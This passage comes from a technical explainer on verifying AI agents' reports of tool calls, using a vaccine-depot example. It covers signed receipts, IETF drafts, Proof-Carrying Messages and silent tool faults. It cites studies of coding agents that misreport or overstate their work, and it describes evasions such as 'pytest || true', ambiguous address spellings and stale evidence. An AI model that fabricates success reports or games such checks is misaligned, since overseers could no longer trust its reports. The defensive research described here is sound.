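Only a normal finish can support a claim that an action succeeded. The type of failure affects what the agent should do next. Suppose the agent asks the database to put the batch on hold. If the server rejects the request, nothing has changed, and the agent can correct and resend it. If the server crashes, the hold may or may not be in place, so the agent has to check before retrying. In 40 test calls, ten for each outcome, the proxy classified every call correctly. It records unfamiliar server errors as calls that ran and failed, which prevents a false claim of success but may misdescribe a call that never started.

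The software also checks the agent's reply before anyone relies on it. It first sets aside negations, conditionals, quotations and code, and a small language model searches the remaining text for claims of a completed action, such as "I have put batch 118 on hold". The software then looks for a valid receipt for a successful call and checks whether the kind of action, the number of actions and the named targets match the claim, so a receipt for a hold on batch 118 does not support a claim about batch 119.

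This check covers the agent's actions but not the tool's output. The receipt contains only a hash of the output, and a sentence needs a receipt only if it claims a completed action. An agent could therefore run a genuine query, falsely report "no excursions", and pass the check. NabaOS is better suited to catching that error because it compares the claim with the number of results.

Maxwell tested the prose check on a frozen set of 250 replies. The check was right on 233, or 93.2%. It found 118 of the 122 unsupported claims and raised false alarms on 13 of the 128 acceptable replies. However, 100 of the replies came from chats in which the models had no tools. With no receipts to match, these replies tested only whether the software could recognize a claim of action.

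Another test used 60 live replies from two open-weight models. The models' tool calls went through the proxy, some with deliberately introduced faults. The software caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims, or 96.15%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 81% to 99%. The software also rejected 13 of the 34 acceptable replies, or 38.24%, so its overall accuracy was 76.67%.

The false alarms had two causes. In six cases, the software did not recognize custom tool names such as "execute_sql" and could not match them to the action in the reply. In the other seven, the agent had honestly reported trying something and failing, but the software split the sentence at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success.

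The receipts did help, since without them accuracy fell to 58.33% and the false-alarm rate rose to 70.59%. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter language model given the same information, was right on 80% of the live replies and raised false alarms on 35.29% of the acceptable ones. With only 60 replies, the difference between it and Epistemic Guard is too small to rank them. Maxwell did not test a leading commercial model, which might do better.

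Maxwell chose to catch more fabrications even if that meant more false alarms, because a false alarm leads to one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. This is reasonable if the agent retries only by rewriting its sentence, but if it repeats the action, it could order a second shipment of vaccine.

### Why prose is harder to check than a signature

A signature check uses exact data and a fixed calculation, so two correct programs always get the same result. To check a sentence, software has to find the claim, work out which call it refers to and decide whether the wording fits. "Hold placed" and "the batch isn't going anywhere" might both report the same successful call, but the second could also be a prediction.

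*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a receipt for each claim in an agent's answer. The receipt hashes together the claim's position in the answer, the passage cited for it, the version of the source and the events that led to the answer. If someone attaches a genuine receipt to a different claim, the hash no longer matches. In tests of this substitution, the combined record exposed about 99% of attempts, compared with about 18% for a citation with a separate log. The design assumes that the program recording the events does not falsify them.

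The combined record ties each sentence to its evidence but doesn't show whether the evidence supports the sentence. Hu and colleagues tested support separately. Their checks rejected all 144 records with structural tampering, such as a changed quotation or reordered events, but a simple support rule accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had worded to get past it. The rule passes a claim if the source contains the whole claim or at least half of its distinct words, so it would accept "the batch stayed in range" based on a source containing "we cannot confirm that the batch stayed in range".

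Having the agent report actions in a fixed form avoids some of the difficulty. Maxwell's software accepts tags that name the action and its target. The depot could go further and require a batch number, an action and a receipt identifier, then generate the sentence for the pharmacist from those fields. The router would compare exact values, and the agent could not reword the result.

### Signing by the runtime, a proxy or the service

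The choice of signer determines what a receipt can show and whose honesty it depends on.

| Signer | What the signer can observe | Who could still produce a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The calls it runs and their results | The runtime's operator, or agent code that can reach the key |
| Proxy | The messages between the agent and the tool server | The proxy's operator |
| The tool's own service | The request it received and the answer it gave | The service |
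| Model provider | The model's request for a call | The provider, which usually does not see the tool run |

The depot can add a runtime or proxy signature without changing the database. However, the depot then controls the key, so the signature is weak evidence for a health inspector who suspects the depot. A signature by the database's operator is better evidence because the depot cannot forge it, but the operator has to agree to provide it.

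*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes such signatures for companies that offer language models over the internet. The service hashes the request and the response and signs the two hashes together. The signature check fails if someone edits the response or attaches it to another request. If the response is a tool call, the signature covers the call but not the result the tool later returns. A database could sign its own answers the same way.

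Requests often pass through other programs that legitimately change them, for example by adding default settings. In AEX, a trusted intermediary signs a record that links the hash of the original request to the hash of the changed one. The customer can also protect the absence of a field, so that if the depot sends a query without a date filter and another program silently adds "weekdays only", the hashes no longer match.

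Long responses may arrive in pieces. AEX adds the hash of each piece to a chain and requires a signature on the final piece. If the connection breaks before Saturday's entries arrive, the missing final signature shows that the list is incomplete.

AEX does not show whether a response is true, whether the service acted honestly, which version of the model ran, or whether the service added hidden instructions. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let others verify a computation without repeating it, can show which model produced an answer. According to Basu, they take minutes per query, and a false report would still pass verification if the model had computed it correctly.

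*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Anthropic signs blocks of its model's reasoning and that Google signs both reasoning and requests for tool calls. The application sends these signatures back with its next message, so the provider can check that it produced the earlier content and that nobody has changed it. Gemini 3 Pro rejects a message if a required signature is missing. The signatures do not give outsiders a certificate to verify. Ansari also found that OpenAI enforces the structure of tool requests and that Amazon's Bedrock keeps audit logs, but that neither signs individual calls. Even a signed request for a database query is not evidence that the query ran.

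An XAIP receipt can carry two signatures, one from the agent system that ran the tool and one from the party that delegated the task. Without the delegator's signature, the receipt is only the agent system's own claim. Before signing, the delegator should at least confirm that it delegated the task, for example by checking the tool's name and recomputing the input hash. But the delegator may sign without having seen the result, and the two parties can collude. If one company holds both keys, the signatures do not come from independent observers.

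### The formats are still proposals

As of December 2026, the formats for tool-call receipts are Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after at most six months unless its authors renew it. The receipt formats differ in what they record.

The XAIP draft, which expires in January 2027, records whether a call succeeded, how long it took, and hashes of its input and output. Farley's draft, which expires in March 2027, mainly records whether a policy allowed an action. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt is not evidence that the tool ran, and that showing this requires another receipt after the call. A depot that mistook an "allow" receipt for such evidence could believe a batch was on hold just because the agent had permission to hold it.

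Morrow and Sogomonian (2026), in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, propose a receipt for the outcome itself. Their example is an industrial control system that accepts a configuration change, but the affected service then fails to restart. The sender sees a confirmation even though the change did not take effect. The proposed receipt would also cover the restart, but its content would still be the executing system's own account of what happened. Their draft expired in October 2026. Toraman (2026), in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, states similar limits for another format, whose receipts do not establish that the inputs were true or that any physical effect occurred.

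Maxwell's software can also read and write AER-1, a draft format by Brennan Zambo that has reached revision 26. The software gave the expected verdict on all 58 of the format's official test cases for reading receipts. This is evidence that independent programs can exchange these receipts, but it is not evidence that the IETF will adopt the format.

Some of the underlying technology is further along. According to IETF (2026), a format called COSE Receipts entered the standards track as RFC 9942 on 30 June 2026. These receipts are proofs about the contents of an append-only log, not records of tool calls. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a working group's document list, includes the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as a proposed standard, but a profile for AI agents only as a related draft. A tool-call receipt could go into such a log, but these standards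 don't specify its fields. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requests a session to discuss a charter for work on agent records, so the scope of any common standard is still open.

A depot that adopts one of these formats now should keep the original tool outputs and old public keys along with the receipts. XAIP receipts do not identify which key signed them, and verifiers normally look up the signer's current keys. A genuine receipt can therefore fail an inspection a year later if the signer has replaced the key.

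### A false answer with a valid receipt

Suppose the database failed to import the cold room's readings on Saturday night, while the room warmed to 11 °C. The agent queries the database for the right batch and dates, and the database returns "no excursions". The runtime issues a receipt for a genuine call with zero results, and a proxy records that the call finished normally. If the database signs its answers, that signature verifies too. The agent reports the result accurately, so its report matches the receipts.

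Maxwell acknowledges that a faulty or malicious server can return a false success and still get a valid receipt. Basu likewise says that NabaOS does not protect against compromised tools. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims that NabaOS rated "fully verified" were correct, and most of the errors came from incorrect tool output. Rerunning the depot query would return the same "no excursions", because Saturday's readings are still missing.

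## Can a second agent check what the first one says happened?

An agent often relies on a tool call that another agent made, and sees only a message about it. Suppose a coding agent has repaired the program that scans the logger's file for excursions. It tells the release agent, which decides whether to release batch 118, that "the tests passed". The release agent has to decide whether to trust the repaired program.

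Coding agents often misreport their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and checked each against the record of the agent's work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), sometimes next to genuine work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for an older version and the new one had not started yet.

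The release agent needs a test record made by someone other than the coding agent. The coding agent's signature would not help, because an agent that misread its test results will sign its mistaken account of them.

### How a Proof-Carrying Message works

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), attaches such records to the message. It relies on two programs that the sending agent cannot control. The executor runs tool calls on the agent's behalf. The attesting signer holds the keys and keeps an append-only log of every call. For the coding agent's claim, the steps are:

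1. The agent asks to run "pytest tests/test_excursions.py". (Pytest is a program that runs tests written in Python.) The signer checks the request against the depot's policy and logs its decision. The log entry contains a keyed hash of the command instead of the command itself, and the signer gives the random key for that hash only to this agent.
2. The executor runs the command and reports the outcome to the signer over its own authenticated connection. The signer adds the outcome to the log.
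3. The signer issues a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's current length and root hash.
4. The agent writes its message. It states the claim in a fixed form, with the exact command, and attaches the records of the decision and the outcome, an inclusion proof for each, and the key that opens the hashed command.
5. The signer adds the time, an identifier and a nonce, then signs the whole message. It signs only in the name of the agent that asked, and it does not judge the claim.
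6. The release agent's software checks everything offline, using a public key that it obtained in advance.

In the last step, the software verifies the signature, confirms that the message is addressed to the release agent and is not a replay, and checks both inclusion proofs. The records must come from the coding agent's own session, so the agent cannot cite another agent's successful tests. The opened command must hash to the value in the log and exactly match the command in the claim, and the executor must have recorded success. A message with one test claim is about 4.2 kilobytes, nine times its size without the proof, and the sender waits about a second for a checkpoint that covers its records.

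### What the agent reports and what the executor records

The coding agent could also run the tests itself and report the result to the signer. The signer would log this report too, and the agent could attach a valid inclusion proof for it. But the proof would show only that the agent had reported a pass.

PCM labels each result "T1" if the agent reported it and "T2" if an executor or a similar trusted program did. The signer sets the label based on which program delivered the result, so an agent can't change it by writing "T2" in its own report. Only a T2 result can prove that the tests passed. In Ghosh's experiments, all 72 claims that rested only on T1 results were classed as unproven.

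Approvals need similar care because an agent names its own calls. It could label a harmless file read "release-118", get the head pharmacist to approve it, and then tell other agents that the pharmacist approved "release-118". To prove an approval, PCM requires three linked records: the pharmacist's answer, the request it answered, and the decision that shows which tool the agent asked to use. The verifier can also compare the approved details with the current request. Ghosh added this comparison after an early version accepted six messages that cited approval for a smaller or different request.

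A message can also carry a grant, which states what the sender may ask for. Every chain of grants begins with a named person's approval, and each later grant can only narrow the one before. If the pharmacist lets one agent request up to 500 vials for the next hour, that agent can pass on permission for 200 vials but not for 600.

### Proven, unproven or failed

The verifier gives each claim one of three results. For "the tests passed", the main conditions are:

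| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Proven | The executor recorded that exactly this command ran and succeeded |
| Unproven | The message has no evidence for the claim, or only the agent's own report supports it |
| Failed | The evidence does not verify, the executor recorded a failure, no attached record concerns this command, or the command is not a permitted test command |

The release agent can't tell from a message without evidence whether the tests passed. The coding agent may have run them successfully on a machine without an executor. If the verifier treated claims without evidence as false, it would treat this agent like one whose tests had failed. The release agent can ask for a new run through the executor when evidence is missing, but it should refuse the program when the tests failed. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the verifier marked all 60 as accepted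 but unproven.

A sender could try to exploit this leniency by leaving out evidence against its claim. PCM prevents this in one case. It rejects a claim based on the command "pytest || true", even when the sender attaches nothing, because that command reports success whether or not the tests pass. More generally, PCM requires the command to consist of plain words and begin with one of 42 listed ways of starting a test program.

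True claims can also fail the check. In two honest messages, an agent said it had contacted a web server that had answered "404" (page not found). The agent had reached the server, but both claims failed because the executor recorded the answer as an error.

If any claim fails, the receiver rejects the message. If no claim fails but some are unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven claims as resting only on the sender's word. A receiver can also require proof of particular claims and reject any message without it, which is the sensible setting for a program that helps decide whether to release a vaccine.

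A proven claim means only that one command ran through an executor and reported success, and some test programs report success even when their settings select no tests. Ghosh therefore tells receivers to keep their own list of acceptable test commands. Even a real test may not cover what matters. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, a plugin passed a test with a simulated client and the agent said it should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

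### How many false messages got through

Ghosh built a benchmark of 926 messages from real runs of the signer. The runs included test suites that passed, suites that failed, web requests, file writes and human approvals. There were 712 false messages, which fell into 16 classes such as invented events, altered records, replays and widened grants. The labels came from what had happened in the runs, not from a verifier.

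| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain agent messaging) | 712 |
| A signed description of the sending agent | 712 |
| The sender's signature on a web request, with replay checks | 682 |
| The message signature only | 643 |
| Proof that the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment mandates | 504 |
| Web-request signature, log proof and mandates together | 365 |
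| All of PCM's checks | 10 |

The "message signature only" row overstates how much signatures alone would catch. In this test the key belonged to PCM's signer, so the check caught messages with a forged or missing signature. A lying agent with its own key could have signed those messages. Requiring proof that a record is in the log stops forged records, but an agent can still cite a genuine record that does not support its claim. PCM's advantage comes mainly from its rules about which record proves which claim.

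All 10 false messages that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five, a test suite had passed, then the code changed and the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten. PCM rejected 626 of the remaining false messages and marked 76 "accept-unproven". A receiver that treated "accept-unproven" as "accept" would have acted on 86 false messages, or 12%.

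Ghosh set four targets before the first run, and PCM missed two of them. The missed targets were to accept no false messages and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence. PCM proved 76 of those 78 claims, or 97.4%, and the two it failed to prove were the "404" cases.

PCM will probably do worse elsewhere, because Ghosh designed both the protocol and the false messages used to test it. An earlier run accepted 23 of 687 false messages, and Ghosh then changed the protocol to stop the 13 that did not involve stale evidence. The final set contains nearly all the earlier messages, so the figure of 10 comes mostly from testing PCM against attacks its designer had already seen.

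The comparison with other protocols is weaker still. Ghosh modelled six of them from their specifications and did not run their software. Several also have a different purpose. Payment mandates, for example, record who authorized a purchase, so they could not have caught any of the 450 lies about tests, web servers and files. The table shows that existing protocols don't check these claims, but it doesn't show that they fail at what they were designed to do.

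### Claims that no record states

PCM can prove only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a web server, and that it wrote a file. Many false reports are about other things. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from cases where a user challenged an agent and the agent then admitted the problem. In 69% of the claims, the agent overstated its success, for example by calling unfinished work complete. The depot needs to know that the repaired program finds every excursion, and no single log record shows that.

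A language model can compare an agent's claims about its work with the full record of that work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of the ways reports go wrong. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a short request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

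The detector covers far more kinds of claim than PCM, but it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the record it reads. The two approaches could be combined. An executor's log could provide a record that the coding agent did not write, and the detector could check the claims for which PCM has no rule.

### When two programs read the same text differently

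A numerical internet address such as 127.0.0.1 has four parts, and programs differ in how they read a part that begins with a zero. A common older function reads such a part as octal (base 8), so 0127 becomes 1 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 7 = 87. The macOS program that looks up addresses ignores the zero and reads 127.

In Ghosh's benchmark, an executor on a Mac fetched a page from "0127.0.0.1". The Mac connected to 127.0.0.1, its own address, but the sender claimed to have reached 87.0.0.1. The claim fails if the verifier reads the address as the Mac did, but a verifier that reads 0127 as octal, which equals 87, finds a matching record and calls the claim proven. PCM used the octal reading at the time and accepted seven lies of this kind. If 87.0.0.1 had been the vaccine manufacturer's server, the release agent would have wrongly accepted the stability data as the manufacturer's.

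Ghosh solved this by no longer choosing between the readings. PCM now reads such an address only if it consists of four decimal numbers from 0 to 255 without leading zeros, which all the listed programs read the same way. If the address is written any other way, the verifier treats the claim as unproven and returns an instruction for resending it. The sender loses the proof but keeps the message, and gains nothing by finding a more permissive verifier.

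Ghosh wrote two verifiers that share no code, and in the first run they gave different results on five of 879 messages. All five contained a number such as 1e400 (a 1 followed by 400 zeros), which one verifier read as infinity and the other rejected. Both now reject such numbers, and they gave the same results on all 926 messages in the final run.

Strict reading also turns away true claims. The benchmark included 35 true messages with unusual spellings, and PCM fully accepted only five. It marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18, some of them because the sender wrote a whole number as "12000.0". An honest agent can avoid most of these refusals by using the standard form, but its developer has to know that form.

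### Who has to trust the signer

PCM shifts trust from the coding agent to the signer and the executor. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the grants and the log's checkpoints, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Outside witnesses can expose a forged log but not a forged message. If the executor recorded a web request under the name of the tool that runs commands, a successful request could count as a passed test.

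If the depot runs the signer, a health inspector who suspects the depot cannot rely on PCM's records, or on receipts from the depot's own runtime. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving each call sign the record instead. This requires the services' cooperation, which PCM does not, and Figuera acknowledges that no services signed such records in 2026.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a verifier for disputes between organizations whose live systems may no longer be available. Besides the old public keys, the reviewer needs an authenticated record of when each key was valid and what it was allowed to sign. The design also requires a receipt signed by the recipient before a message counts as received. Without the receipt, a log entry could show that the coding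 agent's warning about the program was signed, but not that the release agent ever got it.

### Later changes and missing records

The stale test results were accepted because the suite had passed at some point, so the claim was true as stated. PCM's rule requires only one successful run, so if the sender attached both the pass and a later failure of the same command, the claim would still count as proven. Alqithami's router is stricter because its triggers have to hold for the whole message.

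A limit on the age of the evidence helps, but a developer can break a program within minutes of a successful test. Ghosh proposes two changes for a later version:

- The signer would name the latest record of the agent's session in each message, and the sender would have to include every record from the cited test up to that one. Because each record contains the hash of the one before, the sender could not leave out a later failure. This would add about a kilobyte for each extra record.
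- The executor would test a fresh copy of the code and record an identifier computed from its contents. The release agent could then check that the program it is about to use is the one that passed.

The second change would suit the depot better because it ties the result to the program and does not depend on how much time has passed.

Other designs limit the time between the confirmation and the action, or check the current state. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an independent checker signs each confirmation for one particular action and gives it an expiry time, after which the system refuses it. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate programs through the screen, a separate verifier checks fresh screenshots for visible evidence that the agent made the requested change and that protected fields still show their old values. This can reveal that someone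 has since undone the change, but only if the verifier reads the screen correctly.

The coding agent chooses which records to attach, so the release agent also cannot conclude from one passing run that no run failed. If the release agent asks the log directly, the log's operator could leave records out instead. In Figuera's example, an operator returns only ten of twenty matching records, and all ten pass every check. The operator could sign a statement that its answer is complete, or the signer could send every record to several independent logs so that no single operator could hide one. Ghosh's proposed chain of records would reveal a later failure in the same session, but not one in a different session.

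## Is a tool's genuine output also correct?

A receipt can show that the depot's database returned "no excursions" for a particular query, but not that the batch stayed between 2 and 8 °C. The router has to check that separately, and how it can do so depends on the kind of answer.

| Kind of output | Example at the depot | How the router can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic result | The number of readings above 8 °C in a file | Repeat the calculation |
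| Result that is easier to check than to produce | A delivery route that reaches every clinic by noon | Test the route against the requirements |
| Result with known constraints | The lowest, average and highest temperature of the week | Look for values that break a constraint |
| Report about the outside world | "No excursions" for batch 118 | Compare it with a second source |

### Recomputing a result

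Suppose a tool reads a file of hourly temperatures and reports that none exceeded 8 °C. The router can check this by counting the readings above 8 °C itself. It should use a separately written program, because rerunning the tool's program would repeat any bug. It should recompute only results that come from reading or calculating, and never repeat an action such as placing an order.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a monitor that checks an agent's answer before accepting it. Code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. An earlier version, which used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

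The researchers tested four agents in 2,100 runs with planted tool faults. With the monitor, which also advised the agents after errors, the share of correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of runs ending in a wrong or unsupported answer fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The monitor helped less when a tool returned only part of the data. For these faults, wrong answers fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version without the final language-model check brought no improvement. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. Recalculating from the same rows gives 32,000 again. Likewise, if the depot's file lacks Saturday night, both programs will count zero warm readings.

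### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Some results take much less work to check than to produce. To check the factors of a large number, for example, the router only has to multiply them. Freivalds' test checks the product of two matrices, a common step in statistics and forecasting, with less work than multiplying them again.

Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the tool returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. The router chooses a vector *r* whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies both sides of the claim *AB* = *C* by *r*, calculating the left side as *A*(*Br*) to avoid multiplying *A* by *B*.

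| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

A correct product always passes. This wrong one passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size passes more often. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is *s* + *d* × *r*ⱼ, where *s* depends only on the other entries of *r*. Since *r*ⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this entry is equally likely to be *s* or *s* + *d*. At most one of these is zero, so the wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

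With 20 independent trials, the probability is at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

The router must choose the vectors after it receives *C*, because a dishonest tool with access to them could return a wrong *C* that passes the test. If the tool rounds its numbers, the router has to allow small differences and may miss small errors. The test also can't show that *A* and *B* contained the right data.

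### What schema, range and consistency checks miss

For many outputs, the router has some constraints to check against but not the correct answer. A schema check tests fields and types, a range check tests individual values, and a consistency check tests relations between values. For example, a week's average temperature can't be higher than its maximum.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derived such constraints automatically from records of fault-free tool calls. Their program keeps a rule, such as that a price is positive or that a result repeats the item number from the request, only if it held in every example. In difficult tasks, the rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only the schema flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct results.

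Those faults came from a benchmark and may have suited the program's rules. In another test, the fault types came from real incidents, and the person who wrote the faults had not seen the kinds of rule the program uses. Detection fell to about 46%. The program caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults in plausible text. At the depot, it might catch a negative temperature but miss a false note that a technician had inspected the room.

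A warning alone may not help the agent. In one test, a program attached a warning and a list of other tools to try whenever a result broke a rule. This raised task completion across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, the warning alone brought no improvement.

Checks can also cover whole files. *CyberNeuro* (Ren, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-scan analysis system that checks whether each program exited normally, wrote the expected files in a readable form, and produced values that are possible in the field. The system records a failure if a program exits normally without producing a real result.

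Suppose the agent has to decide on batch 118 but queries batch 181 by mistake. The database returns an accurate count of zero for batch 181.

- The schema check passes, because the count is a whole number and every field is present.
- The range check passes, because zero is a possible count.
- The internal consistency check passes, because the count matches the empty list of excursions.
- The comparison with the query passes, because both name batch 181.
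- The comparison with the task fails, because the release request names batch 118.

The last check works only if the router takes the batch number from the release request, not from the agent. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar gap in checks on agents that extract values from datasheets. It reports that rules that looked for skipped tools caught the planted cases, but that an agent that uses the right tools on the wrong document would pass.

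A result can also be incomplete without breaking any of these rules. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such failures in 15 scientific tools without planting any faults. They confirmed 91 in 198 test cases, most often missing data or problems with searching, filtering and ranking. The tool's programming interface or the code connecting it to the agent caused 77 of the 91. The test cases targeted suspected weaknesses, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary queries fail.

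An agent might receive the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and describe them as "the records". The depot can guard against this by requiring the number of readings along with the number of excursions. An hourly logger should produce 168 readings in a week. If the database has only 160, a result of "no excursions" doesn't cover eight hours of that week. This check would expose a failed import on Saturday night, but it wouldn't detect wrong readings if none were missing.

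### Proofs of computation and trusted hardware

The router can't always check a calculation by repeating it, because the data may be private or the program too slow. It can instead check a proof of computation, such as the zero-knowledge proofs mentioned earlier. The proof system expresses the program's steps as equations, and the operator produces a short proof that all the equations hold for the given input and output. The router then checks the proof against the output and the hashes of the program and the input.

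Checking such a proof is usually fast, but producing it commonly takes thousands of times as much computation as running the program. That much computation may be practical for a count of warm readings, but a router that had the file could repeat the count instead of relying on a proof.

Trusted hardware usually takes much less computation. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The processor hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the program adds hashes of its input and output to the signed statement, the router can verify which program handled which data. Programs in such an environment often run at close to normal speed. However, the router has to trust the manufacturer and the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such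 chips. Some measuring devices can produce similar signed statements about their own software.

Both techniques establish that a particular program, run on a particular input, produced a particular output. Suppose the program counts warm readings in a file that is missing Saturday night's data. The proof verifies and the hardware's signature is valid, because zero is the correct count for that file. Both checks would also pass if the file belonged to batch 181, or if a programmer had typed 80 instead of 8 as the limit.

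### When a second query returns the same error

No calculation on the database's records can show what happened in the room while the logger was offline. The router needs another observation, such as a second logger's memory or a heat-sensitive label on the vials that changes colour permanently. A dashboard that copies its data from the same database would provide no new evidence.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested how much rechecking helps by altering tool results but leaving the source tables intact. In one example, the tool returned the correct revenue of $450,000 but attached it to the wrong store, an error no range check would catch. On 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%.

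Simply starting again worked well when only the first result was wrong. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the success rate from 89% to 100%. A second attempt with instructions to verify the first answer reached only 90%, or 97% with a checklist added.

In a controlled test, agents' accuracy after a second query depended on the quality of the data it returned. When the data was correct, agents that started again were right in all 48 trials, and agents that reviewed their first attempt were right in 47 of 48. When the data was corrupted, both groups were wrong in all 48. Querying again can therefore help when a fault is temporary, but not when the database lacks the data.

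### Do agents notice a wrong result?

*Tools Fail*, an early test by Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), gave five language models of the time simple arithmetic problems along with false results from a broken calculator, such as a wrong digit or a reversed sign. The models often copied the false result even when they could have solved the problem themselves. Warning them that the tool could be wrong helped, and combining the warning with a prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. But the models could check these results by doing the arithmetic themselves. They couldn't check a sensor reading that way, because no model can work out whether a cold room warmed up on Saturday.

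Three experiments from 2026 compared explicit errors with silent faults in longer tasks:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models. The silent fault changed a number by 20% to 60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field.
- Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 400 tasks, each with and without faults. Some silent faults produced impossible values, such as negative stock.
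- Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, started ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, from 167 points in recorded e-commerce work. At each point, the latest value was correct, plausible but wrong, or replaced by an explicit error.

| Study | Measure | After an explicit error | After a silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treated the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agent recovered from a temporary fault, after a warning that tools can fail | 81.4% | 27.7% |
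| Zhang and colleagues | Agent completed the task | 50.7% to 56.4% | 27.7% to 40.3% |

The 58.8% in the first row overstates how well agents detect silent faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. In RITE, the models identified and acted on only 21% to 34% of silent errors. When the values were correct, they completed 72% to 83% of the tasks.

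Agents that noticed an error did not always recover from it either. In RITE, querying the same tool again would normally have returned the correct value, but agents did so in only 147 of at most 1,670 runs with silent errors. When agents noticed the error, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs with a new query and 38.7% of runs without one. Some agents obtained usable evidence and then replaced it with their own assumption.

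Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained more of the variation in wrong answers than the choice of model. Their agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data, but in only 15.3% of runs where the system denied access. After a denial, the agents usually reported that they could not get the data.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompting helps. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models Kraishan tested. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a longer prompt that warned of failures and outlined ways to recover raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success under temporary silent faults from about 7% to 43%. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, an instruction never to invent data did not reduce wrong answers based on partial data. A prompt may help when the value looks suspicious or the agent has another tool to try, but "no excursions"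 looks the same whether or not Saturday's readings are missing. Newer models may notice more than those tested, but they would face the same problem.

### A permitted action can still be a bad decision

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, proposes recording the evidence for each claim about an agent separately. Each entry names the claim, its evidence, the limits within which it holds, and one of four verdicts:

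- *supported*, if the evidence bears out the claim;
- *unsupported*, if the evidence conflicts with the claim or a necessary condition does not hold;
- *unresolved*, if the evidence fits more than one explanation;
- *not evaluated*, if nobody has tested the claim.

Alzahrani applied this to an agent that chose investments in a simulated market. The agent contained no language model. Every investment it made in the reported runs obeyed the rules, such as a limit of 25% in any one asset. Yet at the same level of risk, it did slightly worse than a fixed mix of two simple portfolios, so passing the rule checks didn't establish that its investments were good.

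The agent also had a check that compared its forecasts with actual losses. When Alzahrani bypassed this check, the investments still obeyed the rules, the records remained intact, and the largest loss from a peak was smaller than in any other attack tested. Nothing in the results revealed that the check was missing. The test had only five simulated runs, too few to show that bypassing the check was harmless. Even when active, the check could not certify that the decisions were good, because its score did not measure the risk the agent was trying to limit.

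For batch 118, with eight of the week's 168 readings missing, the record could look like this:

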